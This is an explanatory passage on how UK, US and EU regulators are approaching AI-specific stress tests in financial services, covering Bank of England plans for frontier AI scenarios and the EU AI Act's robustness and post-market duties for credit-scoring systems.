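In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wants the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run the tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

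The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), dated 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with authorities abroad to find out when AI trading agents would all act alike, or "herd". Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test, but the work on herding comes close to what the committee wanted.

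The plans have since become more specific. In July Bailey wrote that AI could make cyberattacks faster and more complex, so a "severe but plausible" scenario would have to be more severe than before. He expected future tests to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that by October AI was also a possible subject for the next test of the whole financial system, though officials had not decided. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a deep recession.

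In November the Bank of England confirmed that its 2027 cyber and operational stress test would include a scenario with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). It also planned a December exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their response to several AI incidents at once. Firms take part in the stress test voluntarily. The 2026 round simulates disruption at a cloud provider, and its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. If the next round follows the same timetable, the findings on AI will come in 2028, and the models will probably have changed by then.

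All of these test the financial system, so a bank could do well in them and still have a loan model that fails in a recession. American regulators have come closer to examining the AI systems themselves. They have asked banks how they limit and monitor AI agents and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The banks' answers will describe their controls, but only a test can show whether those controls work. Bailey has also called for countries to cooperate more in testing AI models before and after release, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

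### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does place duties on the developers of individual systems. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the bank's loan model. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the developer must guard against biased outputs feeding into its later inputs. Developers must also test high-risk systems before release, against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

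After the sale, the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment unless the developer planned the change and covered it in the original one. A developer could therefore retrain the system every year without a new assessment each time if the original assessment covered the retraining.

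These rules cover changes to the system and what happens after release, but leave most of the stress test to the developer. The Act doesn't specify how many years a developer has to test, or whether one of them must include a recession.
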